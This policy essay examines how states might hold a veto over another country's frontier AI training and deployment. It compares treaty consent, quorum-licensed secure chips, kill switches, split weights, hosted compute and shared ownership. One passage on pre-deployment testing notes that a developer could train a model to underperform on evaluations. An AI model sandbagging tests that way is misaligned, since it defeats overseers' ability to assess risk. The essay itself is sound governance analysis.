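British officers at the Thor missile sites could stop a launch by refusing to turn their keys, though the United States had plenty of other missiles. A veto over AI that worked at least as well would need five parts:

- a trigger, meaning a defined event that brings the veto into play
- information that reaches the veto-holder while it can still object
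- a rule on whether silence means yes or no
- a means of stopping the activity if the leader or one of its companies wants to go ahead
- assurance that nobody is doing the same thing somewhere else

One missing part can make the other four useless. For example, an objection that arrives in time won't stop the work if the company has moved it to an unregistered data center.

### Whether the leader can stop its own companies

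A president cannot give a foreign government the power to stop an American company if the American government lacks that power itself. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The reviews are voluntary, and the order does not let the government approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The companies' voluntary White House accord has no formal enforcement mechanism either (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

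In practice the administration seems to have more power than this suggests. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that it was deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (reprinted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system whose rules the government had not published. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes officials for keeping ways to block a model's release or take it off the market, and for imposing export controls on a leading AI company with little or no justification.

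So an American president could probably delay a release that an ally objected to, but the ally could not count on it, because officials who can stop a company without giving reasons can also choose not to. A company might also sue, and the Cato Institute argues that the First Amendment protects much of AI development and use. These reports are about releases and access to finished models, so it is unclear whether the government could halt a training run.

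A dependable veto would need a statute that requires the government to act on a valid objection. Amodei proposed part of such a statute in the June essay that Toda Peace Institute criticizes. He argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's deployment if independent assessors find an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. Congress could give a foreign council's objection the same effect as the assessors' finding, although the proposal, as Toda describes it, does not include this.

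### Trigger, notice and silence

For training, treaty drafts use the amount of computation as the trigger because inspectors can measure it. Forethought's AGI project would require approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the threshold that Scher and colleagues propose.

A company could try to stay under the limit by training a model in several stages. Scher and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at a task) as training runs. They set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for additional training of models that existed before the agreement.

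A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years, and a company could then reach it without triggering a veto set at 10^27. Somebody must be able to lower the threshold, and the veto-holder should find out whether the leader can block such a change.

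A veto-holder needs notice before a training run begins, with enough information to judge the run. Under the Scher draft, the developer would provide all its training code and data and an estimate of the total computation before starting. If it withheld too much, the agreement's technical body could reject the run for that reason alone. Conner asks whether the new US licensing system bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a foreign veto-holder would have to judge a model it could not test.

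How the rules treat silence also matters, because a rule that lets a run go ahead unless somebody objects favors the developer, as the section on votes explained. The Scher draft requires written approval before a run, so a run can't start if nobody responds. Its emergency rule also favors caution. The technical body's director could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

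### Before training or before deployment

A veto over training applies before the model exists, so nobody can yet misuse or steal it. Training is also hard to hide, since a frontier run needs thousands of expensive chips. But the veto-holder would know very little about what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. Two proposed runs of the same size might produce a good medical assistant and a system that hacks into hospitals, and the veto-holder would have little basis for approving only one of them.

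Before deployment, the council could test the actual model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations in which secure hardware hides the model from the testers and the test questions from the developer. Researchers have built a prototype with existing technology. The results could still be misleading, because a developer might train a model to underperform on tests, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. Tests also can't show how people will use a model. For example, searching for flaws in a bank's software looks much the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

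The larger drawback is that the model already exists. Scher and colleagues point out that once a developer has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train next, which takes more invasive measures. Refusal also costs the leader more at this stage. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the company expects $3 billion in revenue from the model. A refusal before training costs the company its expected profit of $2 billion, while a refusal afterwards costs it the whole $3 billion because it has already spent the first billion. The pressure to override the veto is therefore greatest after training, when the council knows most about the model.

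A council could also review the model during training. In the Scher draft, the technical body could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if they showed worrying abilities. Approval would then be provisional, and the council could learn about the model before the company had spent all the money for training.

### Internal deployment

Developers use their own models before customers do, and may never release some of them, so there may be no launch for a foreign government to notice.

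Toda describes Amodei's proposal as a power to keep systems from reaching the market. Such a power would not cover a model that stays inside the company. Automated research is one of the four dangers on Amodei's list, and a developer would do much of it in-house. Testing can also cause harm outside the company. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a veto that began at release would not have covered it.

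The parties could define deployment as any use of a model except safety testing, but a company could then label a lot of its work as testing. They could instead require consent once the company uses more than a certain number of chips to run the model. Secure hardware could help here. Petrie and colleagues explain that it could record when a model runs and which safeguards are switched on.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest separating chips used for AI research from those that serve the public. The veto would apply to the research chips, while fixed rules would prevent anyone from doing AI research on the others. A model that helped to design its successor would have to run on research chips, so it would come under the veto. Hospitals that relied on existing models would keep them during a dispute over the next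 one. The separation would be imperfect, though, because an engineer could ask the public version of a model for help with training code, and the chip cannot determine what the code is for.

People may be a better source of information than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Their proposal would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. An employee would know that a new model had started doing the laboratory's research long before an inspector could infer it from electricity use.

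None of this closes the gap completely. The most workable option is probably for the council to set limits on internal use when it approves the training run. It could require the company to use the model only for testing until the council has seen the results. A recipient with a veto only over release has no say before then, when a model might do the most to increase the leader's advantage.

### Consent under a treaty

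The simplest way to enforce a veto is a promise not to proceed without consent. In the Scher draft, American and Chinese inspectors would be at the training site, and both would have to approve a run in writing. They could examine code and data there but not take copies away.

The burden on the leader is considerable even if nobody ever objects, because it must show a rival's inspectors how its companies train their models and wait for an answer. Recipients would get less than it might seem, because inspectors from other countries would have no right to withhold approval. The draft also lets each member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel an order to pause an American training run.

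Governments could start a veto based on inspections with existing technology, although inspectors would need continuing access to the chips. But an inspector who withholds approval cannot physically stop the chips from running. If the American government let the company continue training or deployment, the objecting governments could rely only on the penalties discussed in the section on commitments.

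### Chips that need a quorum's approval

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would build a veto into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data would pass. The processor would record how much computation went into each intermediate result. Processors across a data center could combine their records and certify that a model was trained with less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing how the company trained it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the AI chip.

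The guarantee processor could also block work that broke a set of rules. It would accept new rules only if an agreed group, such as six states out of nine, had digitally signed them. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

A veto over new rules does not necessarily let a state stop training runs. If the current rules allow any run that passes a safety test, a state that refuses to sign new rules stops no runs, and may even block a stricter test that the others want. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver must sign, the most risk-tolerant one determines how strict the rules can become. Withholding a signature can stop a run only if the rules already forbid large runs that lack specific approval. Aarne and Petrie consider a version like this, which would begin by banning everything above a moderate amount of computation and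 add exceptions over time.

A remote order to stop a chip is unreliable because the chip's owner could block the message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only dependable off switch is a license that expires. The chip works for a fixed period, such as three months, and then stops unless the required states have signed a renewal.

Expiry would let any state whose signature is essential threaten to shut down every chip in the system to win an unrelated concession. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when there is no agreement on new ones. They also expect the approvers to be major states, with smaller countries perhaps sharing one signature as a bloc. A recipient in such a bloc would have to win over its partners before it could block anything.

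The direct cost to the leader might be modest. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that developers would tolerate data center costs rising by 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with strong political support. For a $10 billion data center, that is $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. The leader would mainly lose control, because its companies could not run their own machines as they liked.

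The technology is also years away. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the protected chips would displace the older ones between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

Some versions would be faster to introduce but weaker. Engineers could replace the component that connects each chip to the network with one that also acts as the guarantee processor, though an attacker could separate an added part more easily than a built-in one. Manufacturers could also change the firmware (the basic software built into a device) so that existing chips needed regular authorization, but this would depend on the manufacturers' cooperation and offer less protection against physical attack. A veto needs an enclosure that disables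 the chip before anyone can get around the rules, whereas one that only shows signs of tampering is enough to check what a company did in the past.

Even a mature system would not bind a leading state forever. A country that can make AI chips could gradually leave by producing new chips without the guarantee processor, although this would give the others time to react. It might also find a way to secretly defeat the locks on its own chips while everyone else's still worked.

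Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what states do may be more stable than one that enforces rules through chips. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two rivals, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the first to cheat wins with probability p, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is less than the value of keeping the agreement as long as p is below 0.74. Under verification alone, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps p near 0.5. Chip locks that still held the other side back would raise p.

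Verification is enough between two rivals with similar programs, because each can respond to the other's cheating by racing. A recipient that has given up frontier development could learn that the leader had cheated but could not race in response, so it has more reason than China would to want a lock that stops the leader from training or deploying without its consent.

### Switches, divided weights and hosted computing

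Forethought proposes three physical safeguards against an American takeover of the shared AGI project. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to kill switches in its data centers. The model's weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States.

The plan does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one founder could, New Zealand could stop the whole project, which is far more power than its vote would give it. If six had to agree, the switch would be a poor veto, because the states that wanted to stop the project would need a large majority. A switch is also imprecise, because it might cut off a hospital using the data center along with the disputed training run.

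A switch that cuts power to a building requires no new technology, but it is hard to keep connected when the building is in Virginia and its guards work for the American government. An expiring license would solve this, because disconnected chips would stop when the license ran out, but it would need much of the secure hardware already described. The leader would also risk someone triggering the switch by mistake or stealing access to it.

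With divided weights, a state could block the use of a finished model by refusing to contribute its part of the key. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key so that any six of nine parts open a file and any five reveal nothing. The leader would need permission from five other governments to use a model its own companies had built. It would also risk losing the model, because if four governments lost or destroyed their parts, nobody could ever open it.

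Protecting a model in use is harder than protecting a stored file. Chips need the weights in readable form to train or run the model, so somebody at the data center might copy them before the founders divided the key. Secure enclosures could prevent this by encrypting the weights for particular machines, and the need for them is one reason Forethought proposes the division only "if technically feasible". Dividing the weights also doesn't stop training, so a leader that kept the code, data and chips could train a replacement.

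If a leading state puts chips on another state's territory, the host state can cut off the electricity or send police to the site. The leading state can still use the chips in ordinary times, but it loses some security and can't take all of its computing capacity with it if it leaves the agreement.

Hosting gives foreign states a serious power to delay a training run if they act together, but a single state has very little. Suppose a run would take 100 days on all the project's chips. If all the foreign hosts shut off their half, the United States could still complete the run at home in 200 days. If the eight other founders hosted equal shares, each would have 6.25 percent of the total, and one of them acting alone would delay the run by only about a week. The United States could reduce the delay by building more data centers at home.

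American companies already operate data centers abroad, so governments could begin with these. They would need to make sure that the important runs depended on chips hosted abroad. A host might want to seize the chips for its own use, but the enclosures that Petrie and colleagues describe could make seized chips useless. The host could then stop the leader's work but not take it over.

### Checking that the run has not moved

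All of these measures work only on chips that the veto-holder knows about. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips into registered facilities. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a frontier run. But if training became three times as efficient, that cluster could reach the same capability in about eight months.

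To check new chips, Aarne and Petrie would also have international staff watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, testing one in every thousand would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. A state that distrusted the guarantee processor could insist on a second one made by its own allies. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this might raise the security cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

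Some chips will go missing, and a government could claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site. Under a licensing system, the other states could refuse to renew the licenses for those chips, which would then stop working wherever they were. Without hardware that enforces licenses, the other states would have to rely on intelligence agencies to find the chips.

Few recipients could do this checking themselves. The United States and China have satellites and large intelligence services, while Kenya or New Zealand would depend on what others told them. Recipients like these should ask for their own inspectors and direct access to the chip register, because a leader that controlled the evidence could make its secret training run look like somebody else's mistake.

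### One late objection

Suppose an American company proposes a training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP that will take 100 days. Nine states vote, six must approve, and silence counts as no. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands approve. Germany, South Korea and New Zealand do not answer. Two weeks into the run, Dutch testers examine a checkpoint, find that the model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers, and persuade their government to withdraw its approval.

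| Day | What happens | Treaty consent alone | Hardware approval with a 30-day license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reports the run | Nine governments review the plan | Nine governments review the plan |
| 30 | Six states approve and three are silent | The American government permits the run | Six signatures create a license for this run on these chips |
| 31 | Training begins | The company starts its machines | The chips accept the license |
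| 45 | The Netherlands withdraws its approval | The run stops only if the treaty allows withdrawal and the American government enforces it | The run continues because the license is still valid |
| 61 | The license is due for renewal | Nothing changes | Only five states sign, so the chips stop |
| 130 | The planned run ends | The company has a finished model if nobody stopped it | The company has a model with 30 percent of the planned training |

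The hardware was slower to respond than a compliant American government would have been, but it did not depend on that government's compliance. A one-week license would have stopped the run within a week of the objection, but six governments would have had to sign about fourteen times over the run, with a risk of stopping it by accident each time.

The Dutch objection stopped the run only because exactly six states had approved. If Germany had also signed, six would have remained and the run would have continued. Even on day 61, the United States could restart the chips by persuading Germany, South Korea or New Zealand to sign. The renewal rule matters as much as the original quorum. If a simple majority could extend a license, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for rules, the five remaining states could have renewed it despite the Dutch objection.

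Stopping the chips also leaves the company with a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which may already be able to do what worried the Dutch. The company could use the model internally or continue training it on chips outside the system, unless the license also restricts where the weights can be sent and how they can be used.

### How the forms compare

The table ranks each form by how much it would constrain a leader determined to evade it and by how soon governments could use it, with 1 the strongest or most ready. The rankings are rough and consider each form on its own. Hosted computing ranks high on both measures because a foreign government controls the site, but only if several hosts act together and much of the leader's computing capacity is abroad. Divided weights rank low because they don't constrain training, though they could help prevent a leader from leaving the arrangement with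 a finished model.

| Form of veto | Constraint | Readiness | What the leader gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a quorum's approval | 1 | 5 | Sole control of its companies' machines | Takes years to replace older chips, and the leader might defeat its own locks |
| Computing capacity on other states' territory | 2 | 2 | Physical control of part of its capacity | Delays a run without preventing it |
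| Shut-off switches held by several members | 3 | 3 | Protection against sudden shutdowns | The leader can disconnect switches on its own soil |
| Weights that a quorum must decrypt | 4 | 4 | Free use of finished models | Does not stop training, and someone may copy the weights first |
| Treaty consent alone | 5 | 1 | Time and commercial secrecy | The leader can ignore a refusal and accept the penalty |

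## Whether a leading state would grant a veto

A veto is credible because it constrains the leading state, and the leading state will resist it for the same reason. It could still grant a veto worth having, because the leader and the recipient can value the same veto very differently.

### The bargaining range

Suppose, as before, that when a recipient stops its frontier program, it loses 5 and the leader gains 10. The leader will grant a veto only if it loses less than 10 by doing so, and the recipient will accept only a veto worth more than 5. The table compares three hypothetical vetoes, assuming the leader is sincere and respects them.

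| Veto | Cost to the leader | Leader's net result | Value to the recipient | Recipient's net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier training | 12 | −2 | 9 | 4 | The leader never offers it |
| Some dangerous deployments | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | Both accept |
| One minor use of AI | 1 | 9 | 2 | −3 | The recipient refuses |

A deployment veto might cover the release of models that can break into banks or help design pathogens. The state holding the veto would suffer badly from such a release, while the leader might lose only a few weeks of sales by postponing it. Agreement is much harder when the two sides are competing for power. For example, China might object to a training run because it would strengthen the United States, which is why the United States would want it.

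A recipient could trade something the leader values for a stronger veto. The training veto leaves the recipient 4 better off and the leader 2 worse off, so both would gain if the recipient also gave the leader something worth 3, such as a guaranteed supply of chipmaking machines. But their combined gain would be only 2, compared with 7 from the deployment veto.

A leading state will not grant a veto if the recipient's restraint is worth too little to it. A leader that gained only 3 from that restraint would not grant even the deployment veto. If Leicht is right that middle powers are very unlikely to build frontier systems, the restraint many of them can offer is worth too little to secure a veto.

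Narrowing a veto gives the leader less reason to override it, but the recipient also needs more confidence that the leader will respect it. For a veto worth 9, the chance of that must be above 56 percent, as before, and for one worth 6, it must be above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

### Do states tie their hands?

Reiter argues that states usually avoid tying their hands because they could end up fighting the wrong war. When they do make binding commitments, they bind themselves as little as they can. They prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to change their minds. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough for a member to stay out of a war without violating it. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, sometimes described as a doomsday machine, did not let computers start a nuclear war.

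If leading AI states behave the same way, they will offer recipients the wrong things. They will pay for a headquarters and sign a treaty with a broad national security exception that lets them ignore the veto when it matters most.

But Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, where a mistake can destroy a country. In other areas, he expects governments to weigh credibility against flexibility. A government that wrongly blocks a product release for two months loses some revenue and can approve the release later. A training run that officials expect to decide the balance of power has stakes closer to those of a war. His argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a leading state would grant a full training veto, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would grant a narrow deployment veto.

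His findings also suggest that recipients should look closely at the exceptions in any draft. If the veto lapses whenever the leader declares an emergency, the leader can avoid it at will. It would be harder to abuse an exception that applied only when inspectors confirmed that a non-member had started a training run above the agreed limit.

### Deadlock and extortion

Vetoes can paralyze an organization, as they often have the UN Security Council. They also let a state sell its consent. Suppose a training run would be worth 100 to the leader and harm nobody, but nine states have vetoes and each demands 12 to approve it. Their demands total 108, so the leader drops the run.

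The simplest remedy is to require several states to object together. If it takes four of the nine to block a run, the leader can ignore one state that asks for money. Finke similarly suggests that the agreement of a designated subset of members could be enough to relax limits on AI development.

Requiring a blocking group also reduces mistakes. Suppose each of the nine states has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model and a 70 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous one. With individual vetoes, they would block a safe model 37 percent of the time. If four had to object, they would block a safe model less than 0.1 percent of the time and still stop about 97 percent of dangerous ones. These figures assume that the states judge independently, and the results would be worse if they all relied on the same misleading test.

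The group gives less protection to a state with an unusual problem. If a model threatened only Indonesia's payment system, Indonesia would have to persuade three other governments to care about it.

### Rivals and defensive uses

A veto could also help a rival that has not joined the agreement. If China stayed outside and kept developing AI, three objections that each delayed American development by two months would use up most of the roughly seven-month American lead. Delay can also endanger the states that receive the veto. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help hospitals repair them, but the hospitals remain exposed while governments argue about releasing the model.

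These are good reasons to refuse an unlimited veto, but a treaty could limit the total delay in any year. It could also let a company give a disputed model to a fixed number of hospitals, banks and security agencies while the council considered a wider release. Without a fixed number, the company could call almost any release defensive.

The treaty could also allow members to leave if an outsider started to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. A member that saw an outsider start building could then leave in time to stay ahead. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

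Four months' notice suits the leader better than the recipient, though. A recipient that had closed its frontier program would have to rehire researchers and find computing power, and even the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data center (which uses roughly as much electricity as a large city) takes 12 months to build. The recipient should ask the leader for longer notice than it has to give in return.

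### When later governments change their minds

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. A president or Congress could also end an AI veto, or press a dependent ally to give it up, as the United States did with Britain's right of consent over the atomic bomb.

A temporary veto can still be a fair trade if the recipient's obligations end when the veto does. Suppose the recipient agrees to restrain its program for five years, losing 1 unit of value a year, and the veto is worth 1.2 units a year. If the leader withdraws the veto after two years and the recipient can resume its program, the recipient has lost 2 units and gained 2.4. If it must continue its restraint for all five years, it loses 5 units and gains 2.4. In practice it would also have to pay to restart the program, so even the first case might leave it worse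 off.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, allowed any party to end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice after an initial period of about 14 years. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a leading state considering withdrawal would have to take into account that its former partners might resume training AI systems, although this would not worry it much if none of them could.

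### When companies own the systems

A veto binds a government, but companies train the models and would lose the revenue. It is unclear whether the American government can legally stop them, but it has restricted their models in practice. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos model, shortly after the company had extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, but later lifted both restrictions.

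The government used its power to restrict its allies' access, which is hardly evidence that it would use it on their behalf.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could eventually approve each frontier training run in advance, as they do rocket launches. They would not let a company that refused to cooperate accumulate enough chips for a run. The paper predicts that only a few companies will be capable of such runs and that each will do one or two a year. A foreign council could therefore add its consent to the domestic approval process without reviewing hundreds of projects.

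The companies would probably fight the bargain even if it benefited the country, because they would bear most of the loss of 4 while the country as a whole gained 10. The government could compensate them for delays and still come out ahead. It would be harder to compensate a company that believed a delay would make it lose the lead in the industry.

### Making a veto cheaper

Besides narrowing the scope and requiring a group to object, the parties could limit how long each objection lasts. In the earlier example, refusing to let a company deploy a finished model cost it $3 billion in revenue. If that revenue would have arrived evenly over 300 days before a newer model replaced it, a 60-day delay would cost $600 million. The recipient could spend those 60 days repairing its banks' software, but it could not keep the model off the market for good. A temporary veto works much better against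 dangers that defenders can fix than against a model that nobody should deploy.

The whole agreement could also have a time limit. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits on AI development. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A leading state may accept a strong constraint more readily if it knows when the constraint will end. But Finke points out that developers expecting an agreement to expire can spend its last years preparing to expand.

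Another possibility is to let the leader override an objection at a price fixed in advance, with the money going to the states that objected. Suppose the price is 30 and a deployment would harm those states by 30:

- If the leader would gain 100, it pays and goes ahead. It keeps 70, and the payment covers the others' losses.
- If the leader would gain 20, it cancels the deployment because overriding the objection would cost more than it was worth.

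The price of overriding an objection also limits extortion, because no leader would pay 40 for consent when it could override the objection for 30. The override gives the leader a lawful way to act in an emergency. But states might object to harmless deployments just to collect the money, so independent testers would have to confirm the danger first.

Letting the leader pay to override a veto works only for harms that money can repair, such as damage to a bank. No payment would make up for a pandemic. The parties could rule out paid overrides for the worst dangers, which the leader has its own reasons to prevent. For everything else, the price of an override, like a deposit, would have to grow with the leader's economy.

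### Taking a veto instead of waiting for one

A recipient may be able to demand a veto that the leader would never volunteer. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make if the United States planned to develop AGI alone. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment could refuse to sell them to the United States, or could sell them to China instead. Others could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it.

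Such threats change what the leader will accept. Suppose a supplier's refusal would leave the leader 5 worse off than it is today if there is no agreement. The full training veto would leave it 2 worse off, so the leader would now rather grant the veto than have no agreement.

The supply chain is a promising place to apply pressure because few companies could replace any given supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Winter-Levy argues that controlling such a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

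But the supplier has a credibility problem too. The United States might reasonably doubt that the Netherlands would stop selling chipmaking machines to American customers, because doing so would badly hurt ASML and invite retaliation. The threat would also take effect slowly, since data centers could keep running on the chips they already have. Forethought suggests that threats may not need to be very credible when the demands are modest, but a full training veto is a large demand.

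Market access is a more familiar form of leverage. Any government can already ban an AI product on its own territory, so it has a limited veto over deployment without anyone's permission. Such a ban does not affect training or what a company does internally. The European Union could go further and admit only developers that respected a council's objections worldwide, but its consumers would then have to do without the products of any company that refused.

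Middle-sized states could also form a partnership to build their own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and describes advanced models as useful leverage in negotiations.

Such a partnership would change the bargain for both sides. Suppose it raised the value of the members' restraint to the leader from 10 to 15, and raised what the members would lose by stopping from 5 to 8. The leader loses 12 by granting the full training veto and the members gain 9 from it, so the exchange would leave the leader 3 better off and the members 1 better off. Both sides could therefore accept a veto once the recipient had a serious program, even though no leader would offer the same veto to a weak recipient.

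It is uncertain whether a partnership of middle-sized states could afford to develop leading AI systems. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had about 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, which several rich countries could pay for together. But Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and at anything like that price the partnership would not be much of a threat.

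### What a forced concession reveals

Pressure makes a concession harder to interpret. In the original signaling example, an opportunist did not offer a veto because it would end up 4 worse off. If a supplier threatens the leader with a loss of 5 unless it grants a veto, the opportunist prefers to grant it and lose 4. A sincere leader also grants it, so the recipient learns nothing about which type it faces.

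The concession would still be informative if it went well beyond what the pressure required. The veto would identify a sincere leader only if its harm to an opportunist exceeded 15, the sum of the 10 the opportunist gains and the 5 it avoids losing. Under greater pressure, the concession has to be larger to be informative.

A recipient that can force a concession may not need to know the leader's intentions. If the recipient supplies something the leader needs and can still stop deliveries after the agreement is signed, the threat that won the veto also gives the leader a reason not to override it. If the threatened loss is large enough, a forced veto can work as a commitment until the leader finds another supplier. The recipient should therefore use its leverage before then to obtain something that will last longer, such as control over computing capacity on its own territory.

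### Ownership instead of votes

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that other countries own part of the companies that develop AI instead of holding votes in an international body. In its main example, one American company sells shares worldwide, and any one country can hold up to about 20 percent. The American government can still block unsafe products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

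Bostrom's case rests on the strength of property rights. Courts have long experience of protecting shareholders and none of enforcing an AI council's veto. Influential Americans would also own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a government that started seizing other people's. Foreign investors would pay for their stakes, so the leader would concede much less than it would by granting a veto. The plan would also be easier to start because companies such as Alphabet already sell shares to the public. Bostrom offers the model as an option to compare with others, and says he does not have very high conviction in it.

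Shares would compensate a country for giving up frontier AI only if it got them free or at a discount. A country that pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion has made an investment and received no compensation.

Owning shares also gives a country less control than it might expect from the size of its stake. Bostrom would let some shares carry 1,000 votes each and others only one. If a company had a million one-vote shares and 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, a country with 200,000 one-vote shares would own almost 20 percent of the company but have 10 percent of the votes. Shareholders generally elect directors and do not vote on individual training runs, so even a country with a much larger stake might not be able to stop one. The country would also profit from a popular product that endangered its own citizens, which could make its government slower to object.

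The leading state could still take back some of what it had sold. The United States already limits foreign investors' votes and access to information in some defense companies. Bostrom thinks AI companies might be more tempting targets for expropriation than defense companies, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people. He also concedes that shares would not at present persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though shares might do so if it became overwhelmingly clear that a race would be catastrophic.

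Shares protect a country better against being left poor than against a dangerous model, so a leader could combine them with a small veto. Suppose the veto is worth 3 to the recipient if the leader respects it, and the recipient thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will. The veto is then worth 1.2, and adding free shares worth 4 would bring the total to 5.2, slightly more than the recipient loses by stopping its program. If the leader lost 2 by granting the veto and 4 by giving away the shares, it would give up 6 for a stop it values at 10.
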